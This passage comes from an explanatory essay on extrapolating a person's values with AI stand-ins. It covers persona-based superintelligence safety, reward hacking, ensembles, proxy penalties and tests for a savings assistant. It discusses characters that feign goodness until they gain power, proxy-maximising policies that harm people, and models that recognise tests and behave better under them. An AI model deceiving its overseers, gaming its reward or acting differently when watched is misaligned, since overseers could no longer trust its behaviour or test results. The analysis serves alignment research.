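Bostock (2026) argues in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* that extrapolating the Assistant's values would go wrong even if the Assistant were a decent, human-like character and nothing else in the network had aims of its own. The training text contains no real superintelligence, so a model that becomes one through further training has to generalise beyond every character it has seen. Humans would also have to change a great deal to become superintelligent, but they would learn and reflect in a human way, adjusting their goals as they understood the world better. Reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics is a very different process, and Bostock sees no reason why the two should lead to the same values, even from the same starting point.

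Present models may not show the problem. In Bostock's example, a robot running Claude wants to make coffee, but a baby is in the way. A friendly character is unlikely to think of kicking the baby aside, and would reject the idea if it came up, because it can foresee the result and knows that it is bad. The character influences both which plans the model considers and which it picks. A superintelligence would face choices involving concepts that no human has, and a character drawn from human writing gives no clear guidance on those choices.

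Hubinger argues that a weak model plays a superintelligent character badly, so training favours characters of roughly human ability, many of them borrowed from fiction. He worries that as the model improves, training may begin to favour characters based on its prediction of how a real superintelligence would behave, and that misaligned characters of this kind could be much better at hiding their misalignment. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned personas at 10–15%. He gave 20–25% to a different danger, in which long training on tasks such as running a business produces agents with long-term goals of their own.

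One commenter replied to Bostock that humans have no examples of kind superintelligences to learn from either. If people increased their intelligence, they too would have to extend their characters to unfamiliar situations, and direct changes to the brain might distort their values as training distorts a model's. It is therefore unfair to compare a specific way of training AI with an unspecified ideal of human growth. This is a good objection to the comparison, but it doesn't make the model's extrapolation safer. It also means that a person's extrapolated values depend on how the person is improved, as well as on the order in which they learn and reflect.

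Another commenter, Fiora, doubted that a model's character would change abruptly when it became superintelligent, because the motives that developers had reinforced throughout training would mostly persist. Fiora worried instead that a character might only have been pretending to be good, and would stop pretending once it had enough power. On this view, developers can shape a model's values in advance, but must make sure they are genuine. Others suggested adding stories about benevolent superintelligences to the training text. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that including more descriptions of well-behaved AI in pre-training leads to better-behaved assistants. Bostock replied that such stories contain a human author's idea of a superintelligence, not the output of one, so they may have little influence on whatever new abilities later training creates.

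A third reply is that developers could avoid the problem by aiming for less. They could try to build trustworthy AI researchers of about human ability, whose characters do resemble people in the training text, and have them work on the harder cases. Limiting a stand-in in the same way would also help. A model that spends a week helping Ruth think through a decision doesn't need to know what she would want as a superintelligence, and she can still tell it when it has misunderstood her.

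Even a model that understood Ruth perfectly would have to decide how much of her thinking to do for her. Suppose she cares about every creature that can feel, and gives the model a list that includes lobsters and newborn babies. Later research shows that one of these can't feel anything by her own definition of feeling. If it is lobsters, she may be glad to take them off the list, but if it is babies, she would probably keep them and give up the definition. A model that only reproduces her original answers will go on protecting lobsters for a reason she would now reject, while one that applies her definition strictly might allow surgery on babies without an anaesthetic. The model can tell her about the research and point out the conflict, but if it also settles the conflict without her, it may act on values she would never have adopted.

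## Testing a stand-in before relying on it

Developers can check a stand-in in several ways before it takes over any of a person's decisions. The easiest checks need only a few well-chosen questions, but the most demanding need some measure of the person's considered values, which the stand-in was supposed to provide.

### Choices that separate a value from what goes with it

Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who explain her options thoroughly, even when she has to wait longer for an appointment, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that she values thorough explanations or that she likes family doctors. Both conclusions fit her record perfectly. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to introduce a test that distinguishes between such conclusions.

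Each trial shows a language model 5, 20 or 40 choices that an invented user made between two AI tools. The user always prefers the tool that pairs one value with one superficial feature, such as avoiding harm with formal language. The rejected tool pairs another value with the opposite feature, such as justice with informal language. The researchers then swap the features, so that the tool that avoids harm is informal and the just one is formal, and the model predicts which the user will choose. If the model predicts that the user will pick the informal tool, it has followed the value. Each model answered 12,000 such questions, set in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.

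Across nine models, only 30% of the predictions followed the value, compared with 50% expected by chance. The table shows the rates for three kinds of prompt.

| Model | Plain question | Asked to reason first | Told to follow the deeper value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
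| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |

Reasoning made the models' predictions worse, apparently because the superficial features kept coming up in it. Showing the models 40 choices instead of 5 made practically no difference, and it could hardly have helped, since all the choices fit both explanations.

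A choice is much more informative when the explanations predict different answers. Suppose the assistant assigns a 30% chance to the patient caring about having things explained and a 70% chance to her caring about seeing a family doctor. Suppose also that whichever she cares about decides her choice nine times in ten. If she then picks a talkative surgeon over a brisk family doctor, the chance that she cares about having things explained rises to 79%. A second such choice raises it to 97%.

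Following the superficial feature isn't always a mistake, because the user's record supports both predictions equally. Ashkinaze and colleagues concede that predicting the choice that fits the value is not always reasonable. The people who checked the benchmark picked the option that matched the user's value in 91% of cases, but the researchers had told them the value, so this result doesn't show how well people would infer it from examples. Models also did well when told the value, so the hard part seems to be inferring it from choices.

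All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so these rates may not describe current assistants. The design is still useful, because a developer can look for things that always occur together in one user's record and ask her about cases where one occurs without the other. Her answers would also show whether the "deeper" value is the one she cares about, since on reflection she might simply prefer family doctors.

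### Comparison with simpler predictors

The mega-study of digital twins showed that a system can predict a person's answers well while using almost none of its data about that person. A developer can test for this by running the same model without the personal data, or with a stranger's data instead. If a stranger's data works just as well, the system isn't using what is particular to the user. The developer can also compare the system's accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer, and with the person's own consistency when asked twice, which is a rough upper limit.

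If B is the accuracy of the best baseline, A that of the stand-in and C that of the person's own repeated answers, then

share of the attainable gain = (A − B) / (C − B).

If always giving the most common answer scores 70%, and the person repeats 80% of her own answers when asked again, a stand-in that scores 74% has achieved only 40% of the attainable gain over that baseline.

Small gains also take many questions to establish. Suppose adding personal data changes the stand-in's answer on 12% of yes-or-no questions, correcting it on 8% and making it wrong on 4%. A developer would need about 300 questions to distinguish this net gain of four percentage points from chance, and few people will answer 300 questions about their savings. Pooling many users' answers would provide enough answers, but it would show only that personal data help on average, not that they help a particular user.

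If the stand-in will choose among options, it has to be tested on options for the same decision. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an audit by Eddie Landesberg that used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. In that audit, a judge's overall correlation with the correct labels greatly overstated its value for picking the best of four answers to one prompt. Some prompts get better answers than others, and a judge can correlate well with the labels by recognising those prompts. A fair baseline for a system that picks one of four options is therefore a random pick from the same four.

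### Stopping the search early

Both of these checks concern predictions, but a stand-in that also acts needs a limit on how hard it searches. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop searching.

They represent a policy as a list of how often the system takes each action in each situation, with later occasions counting for less. This makes each policy a point in space and each reward function a direction in which reward increases. The angle between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies identically. Suppose the designer is confident that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. The system should then stop before the first step for which

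gain in proxy / distance moved < sin θ × steepest possible gain.

The proxy rises fastest when the system moves straight in the proxy's direction. A step of the same size at an angle φ to that direction gains only cos φ times as much. If φ and θ add up to more than 90°, which happens exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ, the step would lower some true reward within the permitted angle θ of the proxy.

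An optimiser usually starts by moving in the direction that raises its score fastest. When it reaches a limit, such as a budget, it has to move along that limit, and each further unit of change raises the score less. In Neth's example, the proxy counts only happiness, while true utility counts happiness and beauty equally, so the angle θ between them is 45° and sin θ is 0.71. The steepest possible gain is 1 per unit of change.

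| Step (happiness, beauty) | Gain in proxy | Distance moved | Gain per unit | Change in true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) to (3.58, 3) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.00 | +0.58 |
| (3.58, 3) to (4, 2) | 0.42 | 1.08 | 0.38 | −0.58 |
| (4, 2) to (4.17, 1) | 0.17 | 1.01 | 0.17 | −0.83 |
| (4.17, 1) to (4.25, 0) | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.08 | −0.92 |

The rule permits the first step and forbids the second, so the machine stops at a true utility of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64, without measuring beauty. But if the designer had wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20°, the threshold would have been 0.34, and the machine would also have taken the second step and lost everything it had gained.

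Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. Across 30,400 data points, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule, and never with it. But using the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any reward function within the angle would fall, even if the true one would have kept rising. It also gives no protection if the angle is wider than the designer thinks. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of true reward. For a person's extrapolated values, the equivalent would be a sample of her considered choices.

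### Several scorers instead of one

A designer can also score each option with several reward models, known as an ensemble, in the hope that they won't all overrate the same option. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two cautious ways of combining the scores:

worst-case score = the lowest score in the ensemble

uncertainty-weighted score = average score − λ × variance of the scores.

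Suppose five reward models all give one answer a 6, while another answer gets four 5s and a 15. The second has the higher average, 7 against 6. But its worst-case score is 5, and with λ at 0.5 its uncertainty-weighted score is −1. Both rules therefore rank the first answer higher.

Coste and colleagues reused the design of Gao's over-optimisation experiments with small open models, and in some runs they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, the gold score never fell with either cautious rule, but with a plain average it eventually fell if comparisons had been mislabelled. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

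Later work is less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that some kinds of reward hacking persisted because every model in the ensemble made similar errors. Reward models that differed from the start of pre-training worked better together than those that differed only in fine-tuning, but they still did not eliminate reward hacking. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation. As an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, optimising its average approaches optimising the true reward, but if the models share a bias, it approaches optimising the biased average.

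Afrin and Shihab calculate how much an extra judge is worth. If J judges have errors of equal size, and the average correlation between the errors is ρ, the ensemble is worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In their tests, four language-model judges were worth only about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth 1.8.

They also prove that the judges' scores can't reveal an error all the judges share. If every judge adds two points for a confident tone, the scores look exactly as they would if confident answers really were two points better. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

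In one test, a very small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. At least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems, but selecting answers by the average score of five judges gave a correct one for only 10%. This was still 2.8 percentage points better than using a single judge, and none of the more elaborate ways of combining scores was clearly better than averaging.

Five scorers trained on the same person's clicks will share any errors that come from using clicks as evidence. An ensemble should do better if its members are trained on different kinds of evidence, such as purchases, considered answers and ratings given after the results are known.

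### A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour

People usually choose a proxy because it works in ordinary circumstances. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore requires only that the proxy's correlation r with the true reward be above zero across the situations and actions that arise under some base policy, such as normal human behaviour. Elsewhere the proxy and the true reward may differ by any amount.

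In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. When everyone drives normally, a higher average speed usually means shorter journey times. But a system that maximised average speed had its cars block the slip roads, so traffic already on the motorway flowed freely while everyone behind the blockage waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the link between speed and journey time seen in normal traffic did not account for it.

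Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward, measured in standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where the gain in proxy is also in standard deviations. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. To calculate it, one divides how often the new policy does each thing by how often the base policy did it, averages this ratio over what the new policy does, and subtracts 1.

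Suppose r is 0.8. If the system raises an option's share from 40% to 50%, and reduces the others in proportion, the formula guarantees an improvement once the proxy rises by 0.12 standard deviations. If the option's share rises from 1% to 50%, the proxy must rise by about 3 standard deviations. The formula thus justifies training a system to maximise the proxy minus a penalty of σ√(1 − r²) × √χ², where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy.

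The table shows the true reward in four of their simulations, where higher is better. The figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Blood glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Maximises the proxy | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Maximises the proxy minus the penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
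| Maximises the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

The penalty has to apply to the situations a system brings about as well as to its actions. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time barely differed from normal treatment in any single decision, yet it took patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Companies that train chatbots usually use the KL divergence to penalise changes in the distribution of replies. For single replies, this penalty covers the situations too. In the chatbot test it did almost as well, at 16.81.

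These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. As Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, a designer who can't observe the true reward can't choose the strength this way. Their method trains a system to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. It achieved better worst-case results than Laidlaw's method and was competitive on the true reward. In the chatbot test, an ensemble of reward models brought only a limited improvement.

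Liu and colleagues still have to assume a value for r, and they say there is no principled way to choose the best one. The correlation also doesn't constrain anything that never happens under the base policy. A designer can forbid or heavily discourage such actions, but can't tell from records of ordinary behaviour whether they would be good or bad.

### Three remedies and what they assume

Neth considers three general responses to proxy failure. One is to require only that the AI's preferences be coherent, without writing down a utility function. For example, if it prefers a to b and b to c, it must also prefer a to c. Decision theory shows that an agent whose preferences obey a full set of such axioms behaves as if it were maximising some utility function. This approach doesn't require measuring anyone's values, but it also doesn't protect anyone, since an AI that wanted to kill everyone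 could be coherent. Requiring the AI to learn the person's preferences as well brings back the original problem.

Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the change in true utility from spending slightly more on it. They prove that a machine will reach the best possible state if its proxy always covers the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and everything else stays fixed. The machine then only moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most. Neth objects that the designer would have to measure every feature and know how much each one matters in every state. Someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. The proof also relies on Compactness, which rules out any limit to how bad things can get.

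Neth's third remedy, "chill optimization", is to pursue the best available proxy, stop if things get worse, and look for a better proxy. It only requires knowing whether true utility is rising or falling. This is the most practical of the three remedies, but it may not improve anything, because things can get worse from the first step. It also fails if the harm appears late, and it assumes that the system will let people switch it off. Even a correctly observed rise or fall may have a cause other than the proxy. An investor might dismiss a good adviser because of losses in a recession, or keep a bad one because of gains in a boom.

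### What testing can't settle

Tests usually sample ordinary choices, so they can miss errors in the unusual ones an optimiser looks for. If a system makes no serious error in 300 randomly chosen cases, its error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. At that rate, an assistant comparing 10,000 ways of investing someone's money might misjudge about 100 of them, and it will tend to pick those it overrates. Testing the option the system selects after a full search is therefore much more informative than testing options at random.

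There is also no set of known correct answers for a person's extrapolated values. A developer can ask someone to think carefully and use a record of the result as the standard, but that record contains errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that random errors in the standard look exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Comparing the judges with two standards whose errors are independent removes this effect. For a person, the standards might be two reflections several months apart. This would account for passing moods, but a lasting misconception would appear in both.

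Testing can also require an impractical amount of evidence. Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of answers to put a guaranteed limit on the judges' error, but the limit was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs. They also compared ratings from two models that might serve as standards. The correlation was 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the models disagreed most where there was no correct answer to check.

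Language models increasingly recognise tests, which can make the results misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases and 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 0.5% of the tests it does. If it recognises 90% of tests, an evaluator would measure a rate of just under 1%, about a fifth of the real one. More realistic scenarios reduce the problem. A developer can also have the assistant make recommendations about a real account while a person decides whether to carry them out. This leaves no artificial scenario to detect, but the assistant may still behave differently once it can move the money itself.

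### A checklist for a savings assistant

Suppose Ruth is 41 and has £40,000 in an account that pays 1% interest. A company offers her an assistant that has learned from her past transactions and ratings and will manage her savings for the highest expected return. The assistant's developers apply the following checks.

| Check | A fault it would catch | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that separate explanations | All her funds avoid arms makers and come from her own bank, and the assistant has learned only to choose the bank | Neglect of something no question mentions |
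| Comparison with a stranger's records | It gives her the same advice as everyone else | Advice that is personal but wrong |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | She approves a bond because she wrongly believes she can withdraw the money at any time | A consequence the simulation leaves out |
| Stopping when gains shrink | It locks up her money for a tiny increase in interest | A harmful move with a large gain |
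| Five scoring models | One model wildly overrates a new cryptocurrency | An error all five learned from the same ten years of rising prices |
| Penalty for unfamiliar behaviour | It borrows against her flat to buy shares | A harmful move that many customers make |
| Review every three months | Her savings keep shrinking while similar funds grow | Harm that appears years later |

The stopping rule might work roughly like this. Moving £15,000 to an easy-access account that pays 4% earns Ruth an extra £450 a year, or 3p per pound. Moving it from there to a two-year bond at 4.5% adds only another 0.5p per pound. If the developers think the angle between return and Ruth's values could be as much as 30°, they should have the assistant stop when the gain falls below half the initial rate, or 1.5p per pound. The assistant therefore leaves the money in the easy-access account.

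It then finds that tax relief adds £25 to every £100 she pays into her pension. Over the next two years, it moves most of her savings into the pension, where she can't touch them until she is 57. The gain per pound is the largest so far, so the stopping rule allows it. The move passes all five scoring models. Many of the company's customers pay heavily into pensions, so the penalty is small, and Ruth is pleased with every review. A year later her father falls ill, and she wants to stop work to look after him but can't afford to.

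If anyone had asked, Ruth would have said she wanted to be free to do this, but her transactions didn't show it and the developers' questions didn't cover it. The developers had used the same incomplete picture of her to estimate the angle, train the scoring models and simulate the outcomes, so a fault in that picture could pass every check.

A limit on the assistant's authority would have protected Ruth better than another test. The company could let it make only moves she can undo within a month, and have it ask her about the rest. She might miss some tax relief while the assistant waited for her answer. But being asked "Might you need this money before you are 57?" could well have made her think of her father.
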